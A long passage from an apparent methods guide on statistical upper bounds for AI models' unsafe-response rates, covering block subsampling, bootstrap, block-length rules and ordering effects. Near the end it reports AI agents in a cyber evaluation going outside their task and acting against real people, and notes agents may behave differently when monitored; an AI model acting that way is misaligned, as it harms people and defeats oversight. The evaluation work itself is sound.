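The 2001 version does not require the scaling factor for a block to become negligible compared with the one for the full test. For a failure rate, these factors are √b and √n, so the condition already follows from b/n shrinking to zero. The new divisor therefore makes no difference in the limit, but in a real test it widens the margin by 81% when b is a fifth of n, and by 19% for 1,000 items and b = 25. The bias that Bertail and Politis describe would justify widening it by only 12% and 1.3% in these two cases. If the blocks are long enough to contain the dependence, the 2001 version is likely to give a bound that is too high.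 An evaluator might accept that for a safety claim, though the extra width comes from the choice of b and has little to do with how uncertain the failure rate is.

Kokoszka and Wolf (2002), in *Subsampling the mean of heavy-tailed dependent observations*, divide each block's deviation by the standard deviation within that block. This helps when a few enormous values dominate the average, but outcomes of 0 and 1 have no such values. The method is best avoided for failure rates because the ratio is undefined in a block with no failures, where the standard deviation is zero. That would be the case in 4 of the 17 blocks above, and in most blocks of a test with few failures.

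### The block bootstrap

In the block bootstrap for an average such as a failure rate, evaluators draw k = n/b blocks at random from the same set, with replacement, and join them into an artificial test of n items. They compute the failure rate on this test, repeat the process many times, and use the spread of the resulting rates to estimate the error of p̂.

The artificial failure rate is the average of k independently drawn block rates. Let Y₁ to Yₖ be the corresponding block deviations and m the mean of all the block deviations. The scaled error of the artificial test is then

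[(Y₁ − m) + … + (Yₖ − m)]/√k.

A *convolution* is the distribution of a sum of independent draws. Tewes and colleagues show that, after centring and rescaling, the block bootstrap distribution of an average is exactly a k-fold convolution of the subsampling distribution.

The variance stays the same, because the sum has k times the variance of one draw and dividing the sum by √k divides its variance by k. The shape changes, usually moving closer to a normal curve. In the example, k is 5, so each artificial test consists of five draws from blocks with 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures. These tests average 6.47 failures and their 10% quantile is 4 failures, so the 90% bound is 0.3 + (6.47 − 4)/20, or 42.4%.

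| Method | 90% bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for independent items | 43.1% | 46.9% |
| Quantile of block deviations | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Same quantile, divided by √n − √b | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Upper end of symmetric interval | 43.4% | 50.1% |
| Block variance and normal quantile | 43.8% | 47.7% |
| Same, with variance divided by 1 − b/n | 45.4% | 49.7% |
| Block bootstrap | 42.4% | 47.4% |

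The quantile bound is the same at 90% and 95% because no block can have fewer than zero failures. The bootstrap bound is higher at 95% because the five blocks in an artificial test are rarely all free of failures.

The shape of the subsampling distribution also matters for safety claims in longer tests. Tewes and colleagues note that if the error of an average over n items has skewness of about γ/√n, the subsampling distribution for blocks of b items has skewness γ/√b, which is larger, while the bootstrap distribution has skewness of about γ/√n. For independent items with a failure rate of 10%, γ is 2.67, so the skewness is 0.53 for blocks of 25 items and 0.08 for a test of 1,000. Positive skew shortens the lower tail, which determines the upper bound. By the usual approximation for slightly skewed distributions, the 95% margin from the blocks would be about 8% too small. Rounding can hide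 or reverse this, because a block of 25 items can only have a whole number of failures.

For averages, the bootstrap performs better than subsampling both in theory and in simulations. Bertail and Politis describe the subsampling distribution as relatively inaccurate, worse than a normal curve with an estimated variance. For an average of dependent data divided by its estimated standard error, the error in the subsampling distribution shrinks at best like n^(−1/4), while the error of the block bootstrap can shrink almost as fast as n^(−3/4). At n = 10,000, these are 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The calculations assume smoothly distributed data, but failure rates are averages of 0s and 1s, so the difference may well be smaller for them.

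The difference in coverage between subsampling and the block bootstrap was small in a simulation by Tewes and colleagues, which used two-sided 90% intervals for the mean of mildly dependent series. With 50 observations and blocks of 7, coverage was 79.1% for subsampling and 82.0% for the block bootstrap. With 1,000 observations and blocks of 31, it was 87.3% and 87.6%. Both methods' intervals were too narrow, and coverage depended more on the length of the series than on the method.

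The main advantage of subsampling is that it also works for statistics whose limiting distribution is not normal, where the block bootstrap fails. A failure rate from a sequence that mixes fast enough has a normal limit, so unless failures are rare, evaluators will usually do better with the block bootstrap or the variance form. The variance form is easier to compute and check. The quantile form is still useful as a comparison, because a large difference between its bound and the variance form's suggests that the block rates are far from normal. Agreement is weaker evidence that the bounds are right, because all three methods use the same blocks and can all be wrong if the blocks are too short or the sequence isn't stationary.

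### Safety data that suit the method

Blocks of consecutive items are best suited to a long, time-ordered log of a deployed model's responses, where much of the dependence is between responses that are close together. For example, a user whose harmful request is refused may try several rewordings within minutes, or a new jailbreak may spread on a forum and cause a burst of failures that afternoon. The blocks capture this dependence even if evaluators have no labels linking the responses. The bound is for the failure rate in actual use.

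Suppose a developer scores 50,000 logged responses and finds 1,000 unsafe ones, a rate of 2%. In blocks of 500, the failure rate has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Independent responses would give 0.63 points, so the estimated design effect is (1.1/0.63)², or about 3. The standard error for the whole log is 1.1 × √(500/50,000), or 0.11 points, so the 95% upper bound is 2.18%, compared with 2.10% from the formula for independent items. The difference is modest, but it would grow if the bursts of failures were larger or lasted longer.

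Block subsampling is practical even for very long logs. For 200,000 observations and blocks of 500, *Scalable subsampling* suggests starting a new block every 250, 500 or 1,000 observations, which leaves roughly 800, 400 or 200 blocks. Skipping blocks this way saves little computation for a failure rate, because a running total gives all 199,501 block rates in a single pass. It helps with statistics that take long to recompute for each block.

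Scoring is usually the larger expense, so a developer can score only some of the responses, such as every twentieth, and treat those as the sequence. If the full log is stationary and mixing, the scored sequence is too. Its neighbouring items are less dependent because they are further apart in time, but the developer should still keep them in order.

Block subsampling suits some logs better than others. A busy service handles thousands of conversations at once, so two turns of one conversation can be hundreds of positions apart, and the blocks have to be long enough to contain both. A user who sends similar requests every day for months creates dependence that hardly fades within the log. An update to the model or its filters can change the failure rate overnight, so it makes sense to compute a separate bound for each period between updates. Even then, the bound only applies to similar traffic.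 If no new jailbreak appeared during the period, the blocks contain no information about how much damage one would do.

Block subsampling can also suit continuous automated testing if the tests draw new prompts from the same source every hour or every day. It usually suits a red-team exercise less well, even though the exercise has a real time order, because attackers learn and the failure rate tends to rise. Items in most benchmarks are just in the order someone saved them, and blocks miss the dependence between related items that are far apart in the file.

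## Choosing the block length

Every bound in the previous section depends on the block length b. The theory only requires that b grow with n while b/n shrinks to zero, which rules out almost no choice of b for a single test of 1,000 items. If the blocks are short, they separate items that depend on each other, so the blocks' failure rates vary too little. Longer blocks keep those items together, but there are few such blocks and they overlap heavily.

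### What each kind of error costs

Suppose that evaluators sort the 1,000 prompts in the running example by template, so that each template fills 50 consecutive places. Of the pairs of items that are k places apart, a share of about 1 − k/50 have the same template. Their average correlation is therefore 0.2 × (1 − k/50), which reaches zero at k = 50. For blocks of at least 50 items, the variance of a block's rate, relative to b independent items and averaged over all starting positions, is

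1 + 2 × 0.2 × Σ (1 − k/b)(1 − k/50), summed over k from 1 to 49.

The factor 1 − k/b appears because a block contains fewer pairs of items far apart than close together. The expression simplifies to 10.8 − 166.6/b, which is always below the true design effect of 10.8. The shortfall comes from blocks that straddle templates. A block of 50 items coincides with a single template at only 20 of its 951 possible starting positions. At the other 931, it mixes items from two templates, which partly averages out the difference between them. A block with 25 items from each of two templates has a variance factor of only 5.8.

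Centring the blocks on the observed rate p̂ instead of the true rate removes a further 10.8 × b/n. The table shows both losses and the typical bound that the variance form gives without a centring correction. The last column shows the coverage the bound would have if the variance estimate always equalled its average.

| Block length | Variance factor in blocks | After centring | Typical 95% bound | Coverage |
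|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 13.4% | 86% |
| 50 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 14.1% | 91% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 14.4% | 92% |
| 200 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 92% |
| True value | 10.8 | 10.8 | 15.1% | 95% |

Real coverage would be lower, because the variance estimate is noisy. *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance* (Nordman, 2009) gives the variance of this estimate for overlapping blocks as about (4/3) × σ⁴ × b/n, where σ² is the true value. The estimate's standard deviation is then 26% of σ² for blocks of 50 items, 37% for 100 and 52% for 200.

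### Growth rates and the missing constant

The best b for estimating the variance balances these errors. In a long sequence, the loss from cutting through the dependence is G/b, where G is the sum of |k| times the covariance at distance k, over all positive and negative k. Adding the square of this loss to the variance of the estimate and minimising the total gives

b = [1.5 × n × (G/σ²)²]^(1/3).

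The best block length for estimating a variance therefore grows like n^(1/3). Hall, Horowitz and Jing (1995), in *On Blocking Rules for the Bootstrap with Dependent Data*, showed that the rate falls to n^(1/4) for a one-sided distribution and n^(1/5) for a two-sided one. Estimating a distribution needs shorter blocks because the bootstrap must also estimate skewness or kurtosis, and those estimates get noisier faster than the variance estimate as the blocks get longer.

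For 1,000 items, the three powers are 10, 5.6 and 4.0. Each must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the strength and range of the dependence to give a block length. The variance formula gives a best b of 11 for 1,000 days of the rain example and 71 for the sorted templates. The rate only determines how to rescale a good b when the number of items changes. With eight times as many items and the same kind of dependence, b should double for a variance and grow by about 70% for a one-sided distribution.

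Hall and colleagues suggested finding the best block length for a shorter stretch of the data and scaling it up at the appropriate rate. Politis, Romano and Wolf (1997), in *Subsampling for heteroskedastic time series*, adapted this rule to subsampling and found that it worked poorly. The block length it gave barely changed when they made the dependence stronger.

### Estimating the constant from the data

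Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, estimate G and σ² and put them into the formula, an approach known as a *plug-in rule*:

1. For each distance k, compute the sample covariance R̂(k), which is the sum of (Xᵢ − p̂)(Xᵢ₊ₖ − p̂) over all available pairs, divided by n. Divide by R̂(0) to get the correlation.
2. Find the smallest distance m̂ after which at least five correlations in a row lie within ±2√(log₁₀ n / n).
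3. Set M = 2m̂. Give the covariances a weight of 1 up to distance M/2, then let the weight fall in a straight line to zero at M.
4. Estimate σ² by R̂(0) plus twice the weighted sum of the covariances, and G by twice the weighted sum of k × R̂(k).
5. Put both estimates into the formula for b and round to the nearest integer.

Nordman later found that statisticians had overestimated the variance of the stationary bootstrap, a variant with blocks of random length. *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009) therefore changed the constant for that variant. It also corrected the simulation results but left the formula for overlapping blocks of fixed length unchanged. *ppw.R* (Patton, Parmeter and Racine, 2008) implements the rule in R.

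In the corrected simulations, the average block length for fixed-length blocks was between 90% and 114% of the best length. The variance estimates were still too low when the dependence was strong and positive. With 200 values and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, the average estimate was 8.2 and the true value was 11.1, which makes the margin of a bound about 14% too narrow. With 800 values, the average estimate was 9.5 and the margin was about 8% too narrow.

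Templates can cause a worse problem in step 2. For 1,000 items, the rule ignores correlations below 0.11. In the running example, the correlation falls below this threshold after 22 places, although the dependence extends to 49, and the resulting b is about 62, still close to 71. But if ρ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, even neighbouring items would have an average correlation of only 0.098. Applied to the true correlations, the rule would then ignore all of them and choose blocks of a few items at most, although the design effect would be 5.9.

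Politis and White advise users to look at a plot of the correlations before accepting the automatic choice. In one of their examples, a small change to the settings moved m̂ from 6 to either 1 or 12. They favour the smallest value in such cases, for simplicity. That is risky for a safety bound when the evaluator knows that templates run for 50 items, because too small a value would make the model look safer than it is.

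### Calibrating on simulated data

Evaluators can also choose b by testing it on artificial data with a known failure rate. Kokoszka and Wolf proposed this algorithm, here adapted to an upper bound:

1. List candidate block lengths between a lower and an upper limit.
2. Fit a model of the dependence to the data, with a failure rate equal to p̂.
3. Generate many artificial tests of n items from the model. Kokoszka and Wolf recommend 1,000 for real data.
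4. Compute the bound for every artificial test at every candidate length.
5. For each length, count how often the bound lies above p̂, which is the true rate in the artificial data.
6. Choose the length whose coverage is closest to 95%.

They recommend choosing the block length separately for each confidence level and type of interval. For a safety claim, a length with 96% coverage also makes more sense than one with 94%.

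The model and the list of candidate block lengths limit how well the algorithm can perform. Kokoszka and Wolf tested it on series with occasional extreme values, using equal-tailed 95% intervals. In the mildest case, with 200 values, coverage was 95%, 90% and 85% for blocks of 10, 20 and 30, and 95% with the algorithm's choice. In the most extreme case, coverage was 88%, 80% and 74% for blocks of 10, 30 and 50, and 88% with the algorithm's choice. The algorithm could not reach 95% there because none of the candidates did.

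Their models are for continuous data, so a safety evaluator needs a model for pass/fail outcomes. For a log, it could be a chain like the rain example, in which the chance of a failure depends on the previous outcome. For the templates, the evaluator could draw each template's failure rate from a Beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 3.6, which gives an average rate of 10% and ρ = 0.2, and then draw 50 outcomes at that rate. But an evaluator who can write the template model already knows the clusters and doesn't need to search for a block length.

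Politis and colleagues had earlier calibrated the confidence level instead. They fixed a reasonable b, generated artificial series with the block bootstrap, and looked for the nominal level (98%, for example) at which the intervals contained the known mean 95% of the time. The table gives the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals for the mean in their simulation of 1,000 series of 256 values with normally distributed shocks.

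| Correlation of neighbours | Design effect | b = 4 | b = 8 | b = 16 | b = 32 | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 93% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 74% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 92% |

The last row is the most relevant to the running example, because its design effect is close to 10.8. No block length in that row gives coverage above 85%, so even a perfect rule for choosing b would have left the intervals much too narrow. Calibrating the level removed most of the shortfall. The rest probably remained because the block bootstrap breaks the dependence wherever it joins two blocks, which makes the artificial series less dependent than the real ones.

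### Looking for a stable range

A simpler approach is to compute the bound for many block lengths and look for a range in which it hardly changes:

1. Choose a grid of lengths, from a few items up to perhaps a fifth of the test.
2. Compute the bound at each length.
3. For each length, compute the standard deviation of the bounds at that length and its nearest neighbours on the grid.
4. Choose the length where this standard deviation is smallest.

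Shao and Politis (2012), in *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap*, use a related rule for one of their settings. Each length on their grid is three-quarters of the one before, for example 40, 30, 22, 16, 12, 9, 7 and 5. They compare the whole estimated distribution at neighbouring lengths and choose the length where it changes least, taking the largest if there is a tie. Trojani (2012) warns that choosing b to minimise the interval's volatility can be unstable, and that calibration can be more robust.

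In the running example, without the correction for centring, the typical bound is stable at 14.4% for every block length from 100 to 200, but this is too low, since the bound with the true variance is 15.1%. The bound is stable because longer blocks underestimate the variance less from straddling templates but more from centring, and the two changes nearly cancel. Dividing the variance estimate by 1 − b/n, as Bertail and Politis advise, removes most of this false stability. The typical bound then rises from 14.2% at b = 50 to 14.7% at 100 and 14.9% at 200.

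A stable range can also reflect only one level of dependence. If each hazard includes several templates, the bound may level off once the blocks are much longer than a template, then rise again once they are long enough to contain a hazard. The grid of block lengths therefore has to extend past the largest group that matters for the target.

### The fixed-b correction

The usual theory treats b/n as if it were zero. Shao and Politis instead hold it at its actual value, such as 0.05 or 0.1, while n grows. A test of any length then contains only 20 or 10 separate blocks, so the distribution of the block deviations stays noisy and does not converge to the right limit.

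They correct for this through a p-value. For an upper bound, this is the share of block deviations that lie at or below the scaled error of the whole test, √n(p̂ − p). If b/n were negligible, this share would be below 5% in 5% of tests, which is why the ordinary bound uses the 5% quantile. With b/n fixed, very small shares are more common. The distribution of the share depends on b/n but not on σ², which cancels, so Shao and Politis could simulate it once for all sequences that satisfy their conditions. They summarise the level to use in place of 5% as

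0.05 − 0.2289 × (b/n) − 0.1325 × (b/n)².

The corrected level is 3.8% when b/n is 0.05 and 2.6% when it is 0.1. The evaluator computes c(0.038) or c(0.026) instead of c(0.05) and leaves the rest of the quantile method unchanged. If the block deviations in the running example were roughly normal, the correction would raise the typical bound from 14.1% to 14.4% for blocks of 50 and from 14.4% to 15.2% for blocks of 100.

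At b/n = 0.2, the formula gives zero. The true error is then more extreme than every block deviation in about one test in twenty, so no quantile of the deviations can give a 95% bound. The corresponding correction for the variance form replaces 1.645 with a larger multiplier, an idea that Shao and Politis credit to Kiefer and Vogelsang.

In simulations with 100 values, the correction brought coverage closer to 95% when the dependence was positive, and it widened the intervals only slightly. Coverage was still below 95%, especially under strong dependence. The correction accounts for the small number of blocks and for centring, but it assumes that each block is much longer than the range of the dependence. Blocks of 50 items violate this assumption when the templates are also 50 items long.

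### Whole clusters as blocks

If evaluators know where each template begins and ends, they can use the 20 templates as the blocks, so that no block straddles two templates. Every block then has the full variance factor of 10.8. Centring still lowers the variance estimate by one part in 20, but dividing the sum of squared deviations by 19 instead of 20 corrects this exactly. The typical bound is 15.1%, or 15.4% with the larger multiplier of 1.73 for 20 clusters.

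The variance estimate from 20 whole templates is somewhat noisier than the one from overlapping blocks of 50 (its standard deviation is about 32% of the true value, compared with 26%). But it is correct on average, while the estimate from overlapping blocks is about a third too low. The multiplier of 1.73 allows for the extra noise but would not correct for that bias.

When the clusters are known, each block should be a whole cluster. This amounts to using a clustered standard error, which doesn't depend on the order of the test items. The relevant cluster is the largest group that counts as a random draw for the quantity being estimated. For a claim about new hazards, each block should be a whole hazard, even if the test has only five hazards and the bound becomes very wide.

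Rules for choosing b are more useful for logs without reliable labels, where n is usually large. In the earlier log of 50,000 responses, blocks of 500 give a b/n of only 0.01. Centring then removes 1% of the variance, and the fixed-b correction changes the 5% level to 4.8%. The evaluator can therefore double or triple the block length if bursts of failures might last longer than 500 responses.

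## Checking stationarity: how the order of the items changes the answer

Every block method depends on the order of the items, and in a benchmark that order is a choice. Reordering the 1,000 outcomes in the running example leaves the observed failure rate at 10% but can change the estimated standard error by a factor of three. Evaluators therefore need to know what conditions a sequence must meet for the theory to apply, and which failure rate the bound refers to under each order.

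### What the theory requires

Subsampling doesn't need strict stationarity. In their 1997 paper, Politis and colleagues proved that it also works for an average under weaker conditions. For a failure rate, these are:

- Every item has the same probability of failure, p.
- As the blocks get longer, the variance of √b(p̂ₜ − p) approaches a single positive value, σ², at the same pace wherever the block starts.
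- The sequence is strongly mixing, and the dependence fades fast enough.

Tewes and colleagues later weakened the mixing condition. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the mixing rate given earlier for stationary sequences is enough here too.

Politis and colleagues had economic data in mind, where the variance often changes over time while the mean stays the same. This cannot happen with single safe-or-unsafe outcomes, because items with equal failure probabilities also have equal variances. If the failure probability is constant, only the dependence between items can change along the sequence.

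Sorted by template, the running example's 1,000 items are not strictly stationary, because items 49 and 50 share a template but items 50 and 51 do not. They still meet the weaker conditions if the 20 templates are random draws from a larger population. Every item then has the same 10% chance of failing before the templates are drawn, items 50 or more places apart are independent, and the variance factor approaches 10.8 for every starting position as the blocks get longer. The bounds in the previous section were too low only because blocks of 50 are too short for the limit to be a good approximation.

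Whether a file meets the conditions depends on the target as well as the data. If the target is the failure rate for these 20 templates only, the same file violates the condition of a common mean, because templates at some known places in the list fail about 37% of the time and others about 3%.

Gonçalves and White (2001), in *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays*, allow the means to differ. Suppose item i fails with probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. They show that the variance from the block bootstrap, which is essentially the variance of the block deviations, estimates the true variance plus an extra term. The extra term is the variance that the bootstrap would give if it used the probabilities pᵢ as data instead of the outcomes. It vanishes if

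(1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² = o(1/b),

which means that b times the average squared difference between the probabilities and their mean shrinks to zero as n grows. They also require b to grow more slowly than √n.

Longer blocks make the variance estimate more sensitive to differences in the means, because random errors partly cancel within a block but a deviation shared by all its items does not. With blocks of 50 and a failure rate of 10%, slow changes in the failure probability with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points add about 10% to the variance estimate, and changes with a standard deviation of 4.2 points double it.

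This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The extra term also vanishes if the probabilities differ widely from item to item but have the same average in every block. Evaluators can arrange this by reordering the items.

### One benchmark in three orders

The table shows typical results of the variance form, without the centring correction, for three orders of the items in the running example.

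| Order | Block length | Contents of a block | Standard error (points) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by template | 50 | One or two templates | 2.5 | 14.1% |
| Shuffled | 50 | A random sample of the list | 0.92 | 11.5% |
| Interleaved | 40 | Two items from every template | 0.83 | 11.4% |
| *True value if templates are a random draw* | | | 3.1 | 15.1% |
| *True value if templates are fixed* | | | 0.85 | 11.4% |

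The sorted order gives a standard error fairly close to the true value for randomly drawn templates, and the other two orders give standard errors close to the true value for fixed templates. But an evaluator who shuffles the file and then makes a claim about new templates reports a standard error less than a third of the true one.

Shuffling has this effect because it makes the items *exchangeable*, meaning that every reordering has the same joint distribution. An exchangeable sequence is stationary, since all stretches of the same length have the same joint distribution. But it is mixing only if the items are independent, because two items have the same correlation whether they are neighbours or 900 places apart.

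In the sorted file, an item has a correlation of 0.2 with 49 others and none with the remaining 950. After a random shuffle, any two positions share a template with probability 49/999, so every pair has a correlation of 0.2 × 49/999, or 0.0098. The design effect for the whole test is still 1 + 999 × 0.0098 = 10.8. But a correlation of 0.0098 is too small to notice in a plot, and a block of 50 items contains little of the total dependence. The block's variance factor around the true rate is 1 + 49 × 0.0098 = 1.48.

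Even this small excess disappears when evaluators subtract the observed rate p̂ from each block rate. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) show why in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*. By de Finetti's theorem, the outcomes in an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behave like tosses of a single coin whose bias was drawn at random. Subtracting the full test's rate from a block's rate gives each item in the block a weight of 1/b − 1/n and every other item a weight of −1/n. These weights add to zero, so the coin's bias cancels exactly.

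Drawing the 20 templates is like drawing the coin. The failure rate varies from one draw of 20 templates to the next with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which accounts for nearly all of the true standard error of 3.1. Every block in the shuffled file comes from the same 20 templates, so the differences between blocks don't reflect this variation.

Each block in the shuffled file is a simple random sample from the list. The deviation of its failure rate from p̂ has a variance of about p̂(1 − p̂)/b × (1 − b/n), where the last factor appears because the block is part of the list. Rescaling to the full test gives a standard error of 0.92 points, which is the usual standard error for independent items, 0.95 points, times √0.95. Block subsampling on a shuffled file therefore gives almost the same standard error as treating the items as independent.

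Lin and colleagues show the difference between the two targets by running six small open-weight models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. By their bound, a random subset of 5,000 questions gives a score within 1.54 percentage points of the full score at least 95% of the time. With all 14,042 questions, this error is zero. If the subjects instead stand for a wider population, the 95% margins for the average over subjects range from 3.3 to 5.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 points from the formula for independent questions. The difference between these margins somewhat overstates the effect of dependence, because Lin and colleagues use a conservative inequality that by itself makes a margin about 1.4 times as wide as the normal curve does. They also estimate the variation between subjects from a fitted model.

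The interleaved order takes one request from each of the 20 templates, then another from each, and so on. With fixed templates, the failure probabilities repeat every 20 places. Interleaving doesn't reduce the differences between them, so the condition of Gonçalves and White fails. Synowiecki (2007), in *Consistency and application of moving block bootstrap for non-stationary time series*, proved that the block bootstrap nevertheless gives the right distribution for a periodic sequence if the sequence is strongly mixing, its covariances have a finite sum, and its average has a normal limit.

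The method works for periodic sequences because every complete cycle has the same average failure probability. Only an incomplete cycle at the end of a block can move the block's average probability away from p̄. This deviation shrinks like 1/b, so its square multiplied by b also shrinks to zero. Evaluators therefore don't need to know the cycle length or choose b to fit it. With b = 50, which covers two and a half cycles, the standard error in the running example is 0.84 points instead of 0.83. Tewes and colleagues extended the result to subsampling under weaker assumptions than Synowiecki's.

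The small shortfall from 0.85 comes from centring, and dividing the variance estimate by 1 − b/n removes it. The shuffled order gives a slightly higher standard error because the number of items from each template varies from block to block, even though every repetition of the test with the same design would have exactly 50 items per template.

Files can also contain unintended cycles. BBQ, for example, has sets of four related items, which may be saved in the same order throughout. *Almost Periodically Correlated Time Series in Business Fluctuations Analysis* (Lenart and Pipień, 2012) uses subsampling to test whether the mean of a series contains a cycle of a given length, and applies the test to the business cycle in Polish industrial production. Evaluators could use the same test on a benchmark file, though a cycle of four items does little harm if the blocks contain dozens of items.

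These results suggest that evaluators should keep each group together in the file and use blocks much longer than a group if differences between groups should count as sampling error, but spread each group's items evenly through the file if the groups are a fixed part of the target.

A crossed design allows this for only one of its two factors. Suppose evaluators sort SORRY-Bench by its 21 wordings. Each stretch of 440 items then contains every request once, so the requests are interleaved. With long blocks, the estimated error includes differences between wordings but leaves out differences between requests. Sorting by request has the opposite effect. Neither order gives a bound for new requests in new wordings.

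### Five hazard categories in sorted order

Sorting can also make a bound far too high. For example, a test might have five hazard categories of 200 independent prompts each, saved one category after another. The observed failure rates are 0%, 0%, 2%, 5% and 30%, which gives 74 failures in 1,000 items, or 7.4%.

If the target is the failure rate for this fixed mix of hazards, differences between categories cause no sampling error. The variance of the observed rate is then the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the five categories (0.0554) divided by 1,000. This gives a standard error of 0.74 percentage points and a 95% upper bound of 8.6%.

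If the five hazards are instead a random draw from a larger population of hazards, the test contains only five independent observations. Their standard deviation is 12.8 points, so the standard error of the average is 12.8/√5, or 5.7 points. With the larger multiplier of 2.13 for five observations, the bound is 19.6%. This bound is still rough because one category accounts for 60 of the 74 failures and the calculation assumes that category rates are normally distributed.

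Block subsampling on the sorted file gives neither answer. The next table uses adjacent blocks, which fit exactly into the categories and keep the arithmetic simple.

| Block length | Block variance and normal quantile | Quantile of block deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 25 | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 15.9% | 10.7% |

With fully overlapping blocks of 50, the bound from the block variance is 11.6% instead of 11.8%, because some blocks straddle two categories.

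Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, explain the rise in the middle column. They study a sequence whose mean shifts from one stretch to the next and show that in a long sequence the shifts add the same positive amount to the sample covariance at every distance. This amount is the variance between the stretches,

d = Σ rⱼ(pⱼ − p̄)²,

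where rⱼ is the share of the items in stretch j. For the five categories, d is 0.0131.

A block variance combines the covariances at all distances up to b, so it grows by about b × d. With blocks of 50, this adds 0.66 to a true value of only 0.055. The variance estimate is about 13 times too large for the fixed mix, and the standard error is 2.7 points instead of 0.74. The items in this example's five hazards are independent, so the whole excess comes from the sorted order.

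Casini and colleagues warn that nonstationarity affects methods with long blocks most, and note that the fixed-b approach from the previous section is valid only for stationary sequences. Here, a fixed-b correction would widen a margin that is already several times too wide.

The quantile method goes wrong in another way, because its bound doesn't depend on how much the block rates vary above zero. Two of the five categories have no failures, so at least 40% of the blocks have a rate of zero. The 5% quantile is then the lowest possible deviation, −√b × p̂, and the bound is always p̂ × (1 + √(b/n)), even at a stated level of 99%. At b = 50, it happens to be only half a point above the correct bound for the fixed mix, and at b = 25 the two are nearly equal, but this isn't evidence that the method works.

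A bound that is too high can change the verdict on a safety claim. With a limit of 10%, the developer would fail at 11.8% and pass at 8.6%. Casini and colleagues describe the same problem in statistical tests, which rarely give false alarms when the variance is inflated but can lose most of their power to detect real effects. Another danger is that a developer who fails may try other orders. Shuffling the file gives a bound of 8.7%, which is a reasonable answer for the fixed mix, but only if the developer chose that target before seeing the results.

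When evaluators know where the categories begin and end, they can also keep the sorted order and compute the block variance within each category:

1. Use only blocks that lie inside a single category.
2. Subtract that category's failure rate, instead of p̂, from each block rate.
3. Average the squared deviations, multiply by b, and divide by 1 − b/200 to correct for centring on a category of 200 items.
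4. Average the resulting variances over the five categories and use the result as σ̂².

For independent prompts, this gives the correct bound of 8.6% on average. It is a simple version of an approach Casini and colleagues recommend, which estimates covariances inside short windows and subtracts each window's own mean. The estimate from a window that contains a shift is still biased, but its effect on the overall estimate vanishes as the sequence gets longer.

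The same calculation works for a common mixed target, in which the hazards are fixed but the templates within each hazard are drawn at random. It removes the differences between hazards and keeps those between templates, as long as each hazard has many templates and each block is longer than a template. With only four templates of 50 items per hazard, no block length would do both.

### Drift during an evaluation

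The order in which evaluators ran a benchmark's items can differ from the order in its file. If something about the test changes during the run, the failure rate depends on when an item ran. This is called *drift*, and it is one reason to record the time at which each item ran.

The model itself may change during a test, because commercial models run on servers that the evaluator does not control. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude models' responses between August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and only investigated when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists fixes for the known causes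 on 12 September and marks the incident resolved on 17 September.

The bugs affected some requests more than others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic runs the service on three hardware platforms. An evaluator who tested Claude in those weeks could have received normal and degraded responses within the same minute, with no label to tell them apart. Anthropic described the quality of responses in general, so the effect on the rate of unsafe responses is unknown and could have gone in either direction.

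Drift in the failure rate inflates the block variance and widens the bound, but the result is still a bound on the average of the models tested, which can be lower than the current model's failure rate. Suppose a provider updates a model halfway through a test of 1,000 independent prompts, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 15%. The observed rate is about 10%. The formula for independent items gives a bound of 11.6%, and blocks of 50 in the order of the run give about 12.4%. Both are below the updated model's failure rate of 15%. The 500 items run after the update give a bound of 17.6%.

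Changes to the judge affect the numbers in the same way, even if the model stays the same. They are easier to correct, because evaluators who kept the responses can rescore them all with one version of the judge.

The test environment can also change. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a recent example. In August 2026, the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation activity. An agent with less internet access may succeed at different tasks, and an agent that notices the monitoring may behave differently. Each period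 then needs its own bound, as with updates to a deployed model, even if the task names stay the same.

In a red-team exercise, the failure rate also drifts because the testers learn. If it climbs steadily from 2% to 18% over 1,000 attempts, the average is 10% and blocks of 50 give a bound of about 12.3%. But in the last hundred attempts, the testers succeed about 17% of the time, and an attacker who starts with their best methods might succeed more often. The dependence between attempts also may not fade, because one discovery can influence every later attempt. Other methods are needed to get a valid bound when testing adapts to earlier results.

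Evaluators can make drift easier to detect by running the items in random order. If they run a file sorted by category from top to bottom, a change in the model on the third day affects only the later categories, and they can't tell whether the model changed or those categories are harder. Random order lets them distinguish the two. They can then sort the outcomes by time to look for drift and by template to compute the bound.

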